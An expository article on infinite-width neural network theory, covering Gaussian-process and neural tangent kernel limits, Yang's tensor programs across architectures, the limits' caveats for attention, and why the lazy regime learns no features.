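# Architecture independence of infinite-width network limits, and why it says little about learned features

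## Wide networks, kernels and learned features

The infinite-width limit is an idealisation of a neural network in which the number of units in every hidden layer grows without bound, while the depth, the data and the number of training steps stay fixed. Neural networks are much easier to analyse in this limit than at realistic sizes. Before training, an infinitely wide network is a random function with a Gaussian distribution. During training, under the usual scaling of its weights, it behaves as a kernel method, an older and far simpler kind of learning procedure. A family of theorems called tensor programs extends both results to nearly every architecture in use. However, the network's internal representations do not change during training in this limit, and many researchers think that learned representations drive the behaviour of real models.

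### Networks and gradient descent

A multilayer network turns an input vector $x$ into an output by alternating two operations: multiply by a matrix of weights, then apply a simple function $\phi$ to each coordinate of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, $\phi(u)=\max(0,u)$. With $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, and leaving out additive constants,

$$z^{1}(x)=\phi(W^{1}x),\qquad z^{\ell+1}(x)=\phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}W^{\ell+1}z^{\ell}(x)\right),\qquad f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,v\cdot z^{L}(x).$$

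The width is $n$. The hidden representation of an input $x$ at layer $\ell$ is the vector $z^{\ell}(x)$ of the $n$ values that the layer produces for $x$. The parameter vector $\theta$ contains all the weights. At width 1,000, a single matrix between two hidden layers contributes a million entries to $\theta$.

Random initialisation draws each entry of $\theta$ independently from a Gaussian distribution, here with mean 0 and variance 1. A sum of $n$ terms with random signs has a typical size of about $\sqrt n$, so the factors $1/\sqrt n$ keep the values in each layer at an ordinary size however wide the network is. The rule for where such powers of $n$ go is called the network's parametrization, and it determines whether a wide network learns features. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler used essentially the parametrization above in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

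Training adjusts $\theta$ until the outputs match the targets. For training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with targets $y_1,\dots,y_m$, a standard measure of error is $\tfrac12\sum_j (y_j-f(x_j))^2$. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in parameter space that reduces this error fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Theorists often shrink the step size toward zero so that training follows a differential equation, which is easier to solve than a long chain of updates.

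### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel $K(x,x')$ is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Formally, it must be symmetric, and $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jK(x_i,x_j)$ must be nonnegative for any points and coefficients. A kernel method predicts from these scores alone. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) gives its predictor as a weighted sum over the training inputs, $f(x)=\sum_j a_jK(x,x_j)$, where learning means finding the weights $a_j$.

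Three data points are enough to see how this works. Let the inputs lie on a line, and let $K(x,x')=\max(0,\,1-|x-x'|/2)$, so that identical points score 1 and points two or more units apart score 0. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with targets 1, 2 and 2. Fitting all three means solving

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0.5&1&0.5\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_1\\a_2\\a_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\2\end{pmatrix},$$

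which gives $a=(0.5,\,1,\,1.5)$. A new input at 0.5 scores 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 against the three training points, so the prediction there is $0.375+0.75+0.375=1.5$. At 3, only the training point at 2 scores above zero, and the prediction drops to 0.75. From 4 onward it is 0. A person who looked at the targets would probably have guessed something near 2 for the input 3. This kernel rules that out, and no choice of targets could have changed which inputs it scores as similar, because the targets enter only through the weights $a_j$.

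For any kernel $K$ and any number of training points, the same calculation gives $f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}y$, where $X$ is the list of training inputs and $y$ is the list of their targets.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of inputs, the values of a function drawn from it have a joint Gaussian distribution, which is the definition Yang uses in *Tensor Programs I* (2019). A mean function and a covariance function determine the whole distribution. The covariance function is a kernel, and it is large for pairs of inputs where the random function tends to take similar values.

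Kernel regression comes back when one conditions on data. Start with a zero-mean Gaussian process, keep only the functions that pass through the training points, and the average of what remains is the formula above. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, set out this calculation along with its companion for the remaining uncertainty. In the three-point example the variance is 0 at the training points, 0.25 at the input 0.5, 0.625 at 3, and back to its starting value of 1 from 4 onward. (The targets do not appear in the variance formula at all.)

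Wide random networks enter through the central limit theorem. With one hidden layer the output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

a scaled sum of $n$ independent random terms, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at several inputs. The covariance is the average of $\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')$ over random weights $w$. Deeper networks repeat the step, with each layer's covariance computed from that of the layer below. Lee and colleagues called the result the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

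Lee and colleagues note that in the infinite-width limit, two outputs computed from the same hidden units are statistically independent. For a Bayesian who conditions this distribution on data, examples of one task therefore carry no information about the other, even though both tasks use the same hidden layer. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) gave a related warning that the Gaussian limit may be undesirable because it implies the lack of a hierarchical representation.

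### The tangent kernel and the lazy regime

So far nothing has trained the network by gradient descent. To see what a training step does, expand the output to first order in the parameters around their initial value $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

A gradient step on a single example $(x_j,y_j)$ changes the parameters by $\eta\,(y_j-f(x_j))\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$. Put that into the expansion, and the output at some other input $x$ moves by

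$$\eta\,(y_j-f(x_j))\;\Theta(x,x_j),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how far a correction at one input spills over to another. With all the training examples and continuous steps, the output obeys

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=\sum_{j}\Theta_t(x,x_j)\,\bigl(y_j-f_t(x_j)\bigr).$$

This equation is exact for any network that one can differentiate, and as it stands it is not much help, since $\Theta_t$ depends on the current parameters and these change as training goes on. But suppose that $\Theta_t$ stays at its initial value. Nothing else about the network appears in the equation, so the outputs then follow the same path as those of the linearised network, the first-order expansion treated as a model in its own right. That model is linear regression. Its features are the partial derivatives of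 the output at initialisation, one for each parameter, and its coefficients are the distances the parameters have moved. It can still be a very nonlinear function of $x$. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey, derive the solution in closed form, and at the end of training (provided the matrix has an inverse) it is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(y-f_0(X)\bigr).$$

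This is the three-point calculation again, now applied to whatever error the random initial function $f_0$ left over.

The kernel also determines which parts of that error training removes first. Jacot and colleagues showed that the error shrinks fastest along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the largest eigenvalues. The matrix in the example has eigenvalues of about 1.71, 1 and 0.29. If this matrix were a network's tangent kernel, an error with the same sign at all three points would decay nearly six times as fast as one that alternates in sign.

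What made the constant-kernel assumption worth taking seriously is that Jacot and colleagues proved it in the limit. For fully connected networks with the scaling above, the NTK is random at finite width but converges to a deterministic function as the width grows, and it then stays constant during training. For one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs of length 1, Favero quotes the limiting kernel explicitly. Writing $t=x\cdot x'$,

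$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac{t\,(\pi-\arccos t)}{2\pi}+\frac{t\,(\pi-\arccos t)+\sqrt{1-t^2}}{2\pi}.$$

The left-hand term comes from training the hidden weights and the right-hand term from training the output weights. Identical inputs score 1, perpendicular inputs about 0.16, and opposite inputs 0. The formula does not depend on the task. If the inputs are photographs, the angle between two lists of pixel values determines how much correcting the network's output for one changes its output for the other, whether the network is supposed to recognise cats or read handwriting.

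A very wide network can fit its data even though its hidden units barely change. Golikov and colleagues work through the orders of magnitude for one hidden layer. Each weight starts at order one and moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, which vanishes as the network widens. The output sums over $n$ units, each scaled by another factor of $1/\sqrt n$, so a single unit contributes a change of order $1/n$. These changes all push the output in the direction that reduces the error instead of cancelling, so together they change it by an amount of order one.

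This kind of training, in which the output changes substantially while the hidden representations barely move, is called the lazy regime (or kernel regime). Chizat and colleagues coined "lazy" in 2019, and infinite width is only one way to produce this regime. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of Chizat and colleagues' experiments, in which a network with just 200 hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. When the output is multiplied by 30, the error falls but the weights hardly move. When it is multiplied by 0.1, the weights grow and rotate until they cluster around the teacher's own directions. The teacher's structure can therefore be read from the second network's weights, while the lazy network's weights reveal little beyond their random starting values.

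### What counts as learning a feature

In infinite-width theory, feature learning is a change in hidden representations during training that does not vanish as the width grows. Training that shows such a change is in the feature-learning regime, which much of the literature calls "rich". The feature kernel, $\tfrac1n\,z^{\ell}(x)\cdot z^{\ell}(x')$, is a convenient quantity to track. It is the width-normalised inner product of two inputs' representations. Rotating all the representations together does not change the kernel, which is sensible because such a rotation does not affect what a linear readout could extract. In the lazy limit, each coordinate of $z^{\ell}$ moves by a vanishing amount, and the feature kernel keeps its initial value.

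The word "learn" causes some confusion here. Jacot and colleagues remark that although the individual activations move less as the width grows, their collective variation is significant and "allows the parameters of the lower layers to learn". That is correct in the sense that the lower layers contribute to the change in the output, as the hidden-weight term in the ReLU formula above shows. But they do so without changing which inputs the network represents as similar, so they learn no features by the definition in this section.

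This definition is a minimum condition. Simon and colleagues call the meaning of feature learning "much debated", with agreement only that a network's hidden activations on a given input must at least differ from their values at initialisation. They list a proper definition of learned features as an open problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, usually have more in mind, namely internal variables with a recognisable meaning, perhaps sparse or laid out along linear directions. It is unsettled how that idea connects to the lazy/rich distinction, which is more precise and has much less to do with meaning.

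Feature learning requires at least that a network's representations move during training, and this condition is more informative when it fails. Activations can shift for dull reasons, without the network learning anything that a person would recognise as a concept. In the lazy limit, the representations do not move, so the network learns no features under any of the competing definitions.

### Before tensor programs

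Neal (1994) was looking for sensible priors for Bayesian neural networks and found that a prior over weights means little until one knows what prior over functions it implies. He showed that with one hidden layer and Gaussian output weights, the implied prior becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, and noted that non-Gaussian weights can behave quite differently. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, called this an existence proof and made it usable in computation by deriving the covariance function analytically for certain choices of weights and nonlinearity. In 2016, Daniely and colleagues covered a broad family of feedforward designs, but only without shared weights, which excludes convolutional networks, as *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) points out. Two papers at the same 2018 conference then handled fully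 connected networks of any depth. Lee and colleagues mainly sent the layers to infinite width one after another, while Matthews and colleagues let all the layers grow together, which is closer to practice but considerably harder to prove because the inputs to the upper layers are not yet Gaussian at finite width. Also in 2018, Jacot and colleagues extended the theory to training with the tangent kernel.

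By then each new architecture seemed to need its own paper, and Yang complained that at this rate theory would never catch up with practice. He therefore proved the Gaussian limit once for any network that can be written in a small formal language, including recurrent networks and transformers. These architectures share the same type of limit, but their kernels still differ. Lavie, Levi and Kahn observe in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that the networks people actually train often operate far from the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues also list as an open problem whether, and in what sense, large models trained in different ways end up with similar representations. A precise answer would justify applying a theory built on one model to others. This raises the question of whether the type of limit shared by nearly every architecture tells us what trained networks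 have in common.

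## What is proved about untrained networks of any architecture

A theorem about every architecture needs a definition of "architecture" that covers both transformers and fully connected networks. Yang's formal language provides one. His proof goes through a program in that language line by line, regardless of whether a line belongs to a convolution or a recurrent step.

### Writing a network as a program

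Everything in the language is either a vector with $n$ coordinates or an $n\times n$ matrix, where $n$ is the width. A program begins with random vectors and random matrices. Each further line makes a new vector, either by multiplying an existing vector by one of the matrices or by applying a function coordinate by coordinate, so that $h_\alpha=\phi(g^1_\alpha,\dots,g^k_\alpha)$ with the same $\phi$ for every $\alpha$. (Yang gives linear combinations their own rule because adding Gaussian vectors produces another Gaussian vector.) The language has no loops or branches, so the program for a network with a loop must have every pass through the loop written out.

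Here is the program for two hidden layers, evaluated on two inputs $x$ and $x'$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{initial vectors} && g^1=W^1x && \tilde g^1=W^1x'\\
&\text{function} && z^1=\phi(g^1) && \tilde z^1=\phi(\tilde g^1)\\
&\text{matrix} && g^2=W^2z^1 && \tilde g^2=W^2\tilde z^1\\
&\text{function} && z^2=\phi(g^2) && \tilde z^2=\phi(\tilde g^2)\\
&\text{output} && f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,v\cdot z^2 && f(x')=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,v\cdot\tilde z^2
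\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand column is needed because a kernel compares two inputs, so one program has to process both with the same weights. The program uses $W^1x$ as a vector instead of $x$, because $W^1x$ has $n$ coordinates, while the dimension of $x$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. $W^1x$ is Gaussian whenever $W^1$ is. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ that earlier multiplied each hidden matrix is now included in the weights, so their variance is of order $1/n$. The two versions are the same random function at initialisation, and the difference matters only once training starts.

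### The Master Theorem

The program is fixed, so its number of lines stays the same while $n$ grows. Yang assumes that every matrix $W$ has independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_W^2/n$. The initial vectors must be jointly Gaussian. They may be correlated with one another at the same coordinate, but different coordinates must be independent and identically distributed. Every coordinatewise function must be "controlled", meaning that its absolute value stays below $e^{C\|u\|^{2-\varepsilon}+c}$ for some positive constants $C$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$. This growth condition is very mild and keeps averages over a Gaussian finite. It allows functions with kinks, jumps and faster than linear growth, whereas the earlier proof by Matthews and colleagues needed functions that grow at most linearly.

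Now let $g^1,\dots,g^M$ be all the initial vectors together with all the results of matrix multiplications. The Master Theorem is the statement that, for any controlled function $\psi$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi\bigl(g^1_\alpha,\dots,g^M_\alpha\bigr)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\psi\bigl(G^1,\dots,G^M\bigr)$$

with probability 1 as $n\to\infty$, where $G^1,\dots,G^M$ are jointly Gaussian variables that describe a single typical coordinate. No averaging over initialisations is necessary, because one sufficiently wide random network already has the limiting averages.

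One computes the covariances of these variables in program order. For the initial vectors they come from the initialisation. If $g=Wh$ and $g'=Wh'$ use the same matrix, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(G,G')=\sigma_W^2\;\mathbb E[H\,H'],$$

where $H$ and $H'$ result from applying to the earlier Gaussian variables the functions that produced $h$ and $h'$. If $g$ and $g'$ use different matrices, the covariance is 0. The right-hand side involves only earlier lines, so the recursion never runs in a circle.

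If the matrix $W$ appears for the first time in $g=Wh$ and the coordinates of $h$ are nearly independent, then the coordinates of $g$ become nearly independent and Gaussian as the width $n$ grows. Coordinate $\alpha$ of $g$ is $\sum_\beta W_{\alpha\beta}h_\beta$, which for a given $h$ is exactly Gaussian with variance $\sigma_W^2\|h\|^2/n$. Different coordinates use different rows of $W$, and the rows are independent, so the coordinates of $g$ depend on each other only through $\|h\|^2/n$. This quantity is an average over the nearly independent coordinates of $h$, so it converges to a constant and the dependence vanishes in the limit. The next line of the program can then start from a vector with nearly independent coordinates again.

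The Gaussian process limit then follows in two steps. First, given the last hidden layer, the outputs at any list of inputs are exactly Gaussian even at finite width, because $f(x)$ is a linear function of the Gaussian readout weights $v$. Their covariance is $\sigma_v^2$ (the variance of the readout weights) times the feature kernel of that layer, which at finite width varies from one initialisation to the next. Second, the Master Theorem, with $\psi$ chosen so that the average is an inner product, shows that the feature kernel converges to a fixed number, so the limit is a Gaussian with a fixed covariance. The limit fails to be Gaussian whenever something in the covariance stays random.

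### A ReLU network, layer by layer

In a ReLU network whose hidden weights have variance $2/n$, the factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU, which sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero and so halves its mean square. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ have length 1 and inner product 0.5, and the entries of $W^1$ have variance 2. Then each coordinate of $g^1$ has variance 2 and has covariance 1 with the same coordinate of $\tilde g^1$, so their correlation is 0.5.

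The recursion needs the average of $\max(0,u)\max(0,u')$ for two Gaussians with variance 2 and correlation $\rho$. The formula for it is

$$\kappa(\rho)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{\pi}.$$

At $\rho=1$ this is 1, so the feature kernel of an input with itself is 1. At $\rho=0.5$ it is $(0.866+1.047)/3.142$, or about 0.609. The first hidden layer therefore raises the correlation between the two inputs from 0.5 to 0.609. (Strictly, 0.609 is a normalised inner product rather than a correlation, because ReLU outputs do not have mean zero.) Multiplying by the weight variance gives $g^2$ and $\tilde g^2$ variances of 2 and a covariance of 1.218, so their correlation is also 0.609. Putting that into the formula gives 0.684 after the second hidden layer.

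A third layer would raise the cosine similarity to 0.738, and ten layers would raise it to about 0.90. Even perpendicular inputs become more similar, with a cosine similarity of $\kappa(0)=1/\pi$, about 0.32, after one layer. A very deep untrained ReLU network therefore gives nearly parallel representations to inputs that had little in common. These numbers depend on the activation function, weight variance and depth, but not on the particular random weights drawn.

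### Reusing a matrix

Before Yang, the proofs for fully connected networks went up one layer at a time and relied on each layer having a fresh random matrix. A recurrent network breaks this argument. It reads a sequence $\xi^1,\xi^2,\dots$ and updates a hidden state by

$$s^t=\phi\bigl(Ws^{t-1}+U\xi^t+b\bigr),$$

with the same $W$ at every step. After one step, $s^1$ has already passed through $W$, and the result $g=Ws^1$ contains information about it. Given $g$, the entries of $W$ are no longer independent.

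The repair is a fact about Gaussian matrices. Suppose that one knows $g=Wh$ and now wants $Wh'$. Split $h'$ into a multiple of $h$ and a part $h'_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Then $Wh'$ has the same distribution as

$$\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|^2}\,g\;+\;\widetilde W h'_\perp,$$

where $\widetilde W$ is a new, independent copy of $W$. The known vector $g$ determines one piece of the answer, and the other piece is as random as if the matrix had never appeared before. Both pieces have Gaussian coordinates in the limit. The covariance between a coordinate of $g$ and the same coordinate of $Wh'$ comes to $\sigma_W^2\,(h\cdot h')/n$, which is the same-matrix rule above. Weight sharing thus affects the limit only by making certain covariances nonzero. If the recurrent network had a separate matrix for each time step, the covariance between $Ws^{t-1}$ and $Ws^{r-1}$ would be 0 for $t\neq r$. With a shared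 matrix it is $\sigma_W^2$ times the average product of the two earlier states.

Yang checked this on a recurrent network with 1,000 units. Its inputs were two sentences about a brown fox that jumps over a dog, and the longer one differs only in calling the fox "quick" and the dog "lazy". Each word is represented by a vector of 100 numbers. The network produces an output after every word, 7 for one sentence and 9 for the other, so the theorem predicts a 16-by-16 covariance matrix. Over 100 random initialisations, the entries measured in single networks typically differed from the prediction by a tenth of their size or less. The vectors for "lazy" and "dog" are dissimilar, yet the output after "lazy" in the longer sentence correlates strongly with the output after "dog" in the shorter one, because nearly the same words came before. The recurrence produces this sensitivity to context without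 any training.

### The backward pass and the tangent kernel

The NNGP needs only the forward computation, but the NTK is an inner product of gradients, which backpropagation computes by running through the layers in reverse. It obtains the backward signal $d^\ell=\sqrt n\,\partial f/\partial g^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ from $d^{\ell+1}$ by multiplying by the transpose of $W^{\ell+1}$ and then multiplying each coordinate by $\phi'(g^\ell_\alpha)$. These are again a matrix multiplication and a coordinatewise function, but the original language had no transposes. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) added them and proved that the NTK at initialisation converges to a deterministic kernel for the same range of architectures.

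The gradient with respect to one weight is proportional to the backward signal at the unit it feeds and the activation of the unit it comes from. Because of this product form, the contribution of a whole matrix to the tangent kernel splits into two averages over coordinates:

$$\sigma_W^2\;\Bigl(\tfrac1n\,d^{\ell}\cdot\tilde d^{\ell}\Bigr)\Bigl(\tfrac1n\,z^{\ell-1}\cdot\tilde z^{\ell-1}\Bigr).$$

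This uses the parametrization of Jacot and colleagues, in which the trained parameters have variance 1. Each average has a limit that one can compute recursively. The NTK is the sum of such products over all the weight matrices, plus similar terms for the biases. If the network uses a matrix several times, as a recurrent network does, the sum includes one product for each pair of uses.

In the two-layer ReLU example, $\phi'$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so the average of $\phi'(g)\phi'(\tilde g)$ is the fraction of units active on both inputs. It is $(\pi-\arccos\rho)/2\pi$, which is 0.333 in the first layer and 0.354 in the second. If the readout weights have variance 1, the contributions are:

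| Trained weights | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| readout | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| second layer | 2 × 0.354 × 0.609 | 0.431 |
| first layer | 2 × (0.333 × 2 × 0.354) × 0.5 | 0.236 |
| all | | 1.351 |

When an input is paired with itself, each line is 1 and the total is 3. A gradient step that moves the output at $x$ by one unit therefore moves the output at $x'$ by $1.351/3$, or 0.45 units, to first order. The NNGP correlation for the same pair is 0.684, so the two kernels of a single network can differ considerably.

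To get the backward signal in the first layer, that calculation treated the transpose of $W^2$ as independent of $W^2$, which it is not. Theorists had made this assumption for years because the answers agreed with simulations. Yang found that it is justified when the output layer's weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network.

The splitting trick for reused matrices explains why this helps. Given $g=Wh$, the vector $W^\top y$ is a part that behaves like the product of $y$ with a fresh matrix, plus the extra term $h\,(g\cdot y)/\|h\|^2$. In backpropagation, $y$ contains the readout weights as a factor. If those weights have random signs, the terms of $g\cdot y$ cancel and the extra term vanishes as the width grows.

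Without the condition, the shortcut can give a wrong answer. Yang's counterexample has two hidden layers, a squaring nonlinearity, and an output that averages the last layer. At the input he chose, the first hidden layer $h$ is the vector of all ones, and the backward signal reaching it is $2W^\top Wh$. Assuming independence would give coordinates with mean 0, but the true mean is 2.

The theorem also requires activation functions and derivatives that grow no faster than a polynomial, which the ReLU satisfies. It describes the kernel only at initialisation. A separate proof addresses whether the kernel keeps its initial value during training.

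### What the architectures share, and what they do not

Most components of modern networks fit into the language without much trouble:

| Component | How it enters a program |
|---|---|
| Convolution, including on graphs | one vector per pixel or node, with $n$ the number of channels; the filter matrices recur at every position |
| Pooling | an average or maximum over the vectors of several pixels |
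| Skip connection | the sum of two vectors |
| Recurrent networks, including LSTM and GRU | all time steps written out, with the same matrices in each |
| Batch normalisation | a coordinatewise function of all the vectors in one batch |
| Layer normalisation | a coordinatewise function with a mean and a standard deviation as extra inputs |
| Attention | a weighted sum of vectors, with the weights as extra inputs |

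Layer normalisation and attention require extending the language, because they use scalars computed from whole vectors. If such a scalar is an average over coordinates, it converges to a constant as the width $n$ grows, and the function that uses it becomes an ordinary coordinatewise function in the limit. Everything else, including the depth, batch size, number of pixels and sequence length, stays fixed.

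Architectural universality means that each of these networks, when wide and untrained, is a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, at least if its biases and readout weights have mean zero, and untrained architectures then differ only in their kernels. For a fully connected network, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way doesn't change it. The same shuffle does change the kernel of a convolutional network with wide filters, because it changes which pixels are neighbours.

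However, different architectures can have the same kernel. In the best-known example, Novak and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at every position of the image, with networks that have a separate filter for each position and therefore many more parameters. They found that without pooling, the two designs have the same infinite-width Gaussian process.

The covariance rule shows why. Without pooling, each position has its own readout weights, so the covariance of the outputs at two images involves only products of hidden vectors at the same position. By the rule, those products depend on covariances in the layer below that are also between matching positions in the two images. Sharing the filters creates additional covariances between different positions in the two images. These don't affect the output covariance without pooling, but they do with average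 pooling, which mixes the positions before the readout.

The difference shows up with two images that each have one bright pixel of the same value, in different positions, and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the network has one hidden ReLU layer and filters one pixel wide. With shared filters and average pooling, the images have an NNGP correlation of 1, because the network gives the same output for both. With separate filters at each position and average pooling, the responses to the two bright pixels are independent, and the correlation drops to $1/\pi$, about 0.32. Without pooling, the correlation is 0 in both designs, so in this example the limit is the same with or without weight sharing, the defining idea of a convolutional network.

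### Attention with the usual scaling

The phrase "any architecture" needs the most qualification for attention. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token (roughly, each word) in a sequence. The score between two tokens is the inner product of one's query and the other's key, divided by some power of the width. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for a token is the weighted average of the values. A layer usually contains several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel.

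Yang's theorem covers attention if the scores are $q\cdot k/n$, although practitioners normally divide by $\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ makes each score an average over coordinates, which converges to a constant as the theorem requires. When queries and keys come from independent random matrices, the products $q_\alpha k_\alpha$ have mean zero, so $q\cdot k/n$ converges to 0 for every pair of tokens. The softmax then gives all tokens equal weight, so at initialisation the layer has a Gaussian limit but only takes a plain average over tokens. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) points out that such a layer no longer measures the similarity between queries and keys.

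With $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, the scores remain random in the limit. Each converges to a Gaussian random variable, because it is a sum of $n$ random terms with mean zero, scaled so that its variance neither vanishes nor diverges. Sakai and colleagues proved that, for one attention layer with finitely many heads, the output is Gaussian given the scores, with a variance that depends on them. Because the scores are random, the overall distribution of the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than any single Gaussian.

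If one attention head acts on four tokens whose values are uncorrelated with variance 1, each output coordinate has variance $a_1^2+\dots+a_4^2$, where $a_1,\dots,a_4$ are the softmax weights. This is $1/4$ when the weights are equal and close to 1 when one token gets nearly all the weight. Dividing the scores by $n$ always gives $1/4$ in the infinite-width limit. Under the usual scaling, the variance falls between these extremes and differs from one initialisation to the next. All $n$ output coordinates depend on the same few scores, so increasing the width does not average this randomness away. Averages over coordinates still converge, but to a random quantity that depends on the scores, so the Master Theorem in its original form fails for such a layer.

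The effect of the random scores does average out over many heads, because each head has its own scores. Hron and colleagues had shown that the output becomes Gaussian if the number of heads goes to infinity along with the width. Sakai and colleagues doubt that this limit describes real models, which they say typically have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than the width. In their simulations with two heads, the gap between the simulated and predicted distributions shrank steadily as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. At width 256, the prediction also matched the histograms for a single head.

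Their theorem covers one layer at initialisation, and they describe extending it to several layers as challenging. It also assumes full $n\times n$ matrices for each head, while real transformers use smaller ones (GPT-3 has 96 heads of dimension 128). For the smaller matrices they have simulations that agree well with the predicted distribution, but no proof. Most readers who hear "any architecture" probably think of a standard transformer with its standard scaling. The Gaussian limit is not established for that case, and the one-layer result gives good reason to doubt that it holds.

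### Other ways to initialise the weights

The same mechanism can produce non-Gaussian limits in any architecture, even without attention. In *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2021) drew the variance of the readout weights at random, once for the whole network, before drawing the weights themselves. Given that variance, the Master Theorem applies as before. The variance never averages out, so the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes that share one kernel up to a scale factor. If the variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution, the result is a Student's $t$ process, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian process. The rest of the network is unchanged, so the Gaussian limit depends on Yang's independence assumption.

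Many practitioners draw weights from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian. Golikov and Yang showed in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* that, for the hidden matrices, only the mean and variance of the distribution affect the infinite-width limit. For input weights, output weights and biases, the exact distribution can matter. A unit in a deep layer sums $n$ weighted terms, so the central limit theorem removes the other details of the distribution. A unit in the first layer sums only as many terms as the input has dimensions, and that number stays fixed as the network widens.

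Their example has one hidden layer that uses the same random vector $U$ for input and output, $f(\xi)=\tfrac1n\,U\cdot\phi(U\xi)$, where $\phi(u)=u$ for $u$ between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and 0 elsewhere. If the entries of $U$ are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then $f(1)=0$ at every width. If they are standard Gaussians, which also have mean 0 and variance 1, then $f(1)$ converges to about 0.03.

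An untrained network with weights drawn from a uniform distribution still becomes a Gaussian process in the infinite-width limit, but perhaps with a slightly different kernel. The proof requires activation functions with derivatives of every order, which excludes the ReLU but not smooth approximations to it.

### How fast the limit arrives

None of these theorems puts a number on the error at a given width. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, proved a bound that does so up to a constant. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is small if one can pair up samples from two distributions so that the partners are typically close together. For a program with Gaussian weights and Lipschitz activation functions (functions whose slope never exceeds some fixed value, such as the ReLU), the distance between the finite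 network and its limit is at most

$$c\sum_{m}\frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

where the sum runs over the hidden widths $m$. The feature kernels converge at the same rate. Quadrupling every width halves the bound, and this holds even when layers or time steps share weights.

The constant $c$ does not depend on the widths, but it does depend on the program, including its inputs and activation functions. The theorem gives no value for $c$, so we cannot use it to decide whether 1,000 units are enough for a particular network. Simulations are more helpful there. Yang initialised 100 networks at each width from 32 to 8,192, for a simple recurrent network, a GRU, a transformer and a network with batch normalisation. In all four, the distance between the measured kernel and its limit fell roughly like one over the square root of the width. For fully connected networks, Agazzi and colleagues cite a proof that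 the distributional error shrinks like one over the smallest width, which is faster than the general bound.

Agazzi and colleagues also extend the bound to attention and layer normalisation, with the additional assumption that no Gaussian vector in the limit is an exact linear combination of the others. They need this assumption because the scalars in these layers are constant only in the limit, so a linear relation that holds there can fail at finite width. The attention scores must again be $q\cdot k/n$. With the usual $q\cdot k/\sqrt n$, the scores have random limits, and they note that their method, which depends on kernels converging to constants, would need a different kind of estimate.

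## What is proved about training, and why the kernel stays fixed

The limiting tangent kernel of an untrained network describes its first training step. That step changes the weights, on which the kernel depends, so the second step could follow a different kernel. Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, proved that the second step follows the same kernel in the infinite-width limit, for any architecture expressible as a tensor program.

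### The theorem

Their theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights after every single example. At step $t$ the network receives an input $x_t$ and a loss $\mathcal L_t$, a function of the output that already includes the target. With a learning rate of 1, the output $f_t(x)$ at any input $x$ converges with probability 1 as the width grows, and the limits obey

$$f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)=-\Theta(x,x_t)\,\mathcal L_t'\bigl(f_t(x_t)\bigr),$$

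where $\Theta$ is the limiting NTK at initialisation, whatever the value of $t$. For the squared error, $-\mathcal L_t'$ is just the remaining error $y_t-f_t(x_t)$. At finite width this update rule is a first-order approximation with a drifting kernel. In the limit it is exact and the kernel is constant.

The limit is still random because the initial function $f_0$ is a draw from the NNGP, which is the only source of randomness once the order of the examples is fixed. Two very wide networks with the same architecture and different random initial weights train with the same kernel, so given the same data in the same order, any difference between their outputs comes from their initial functions.

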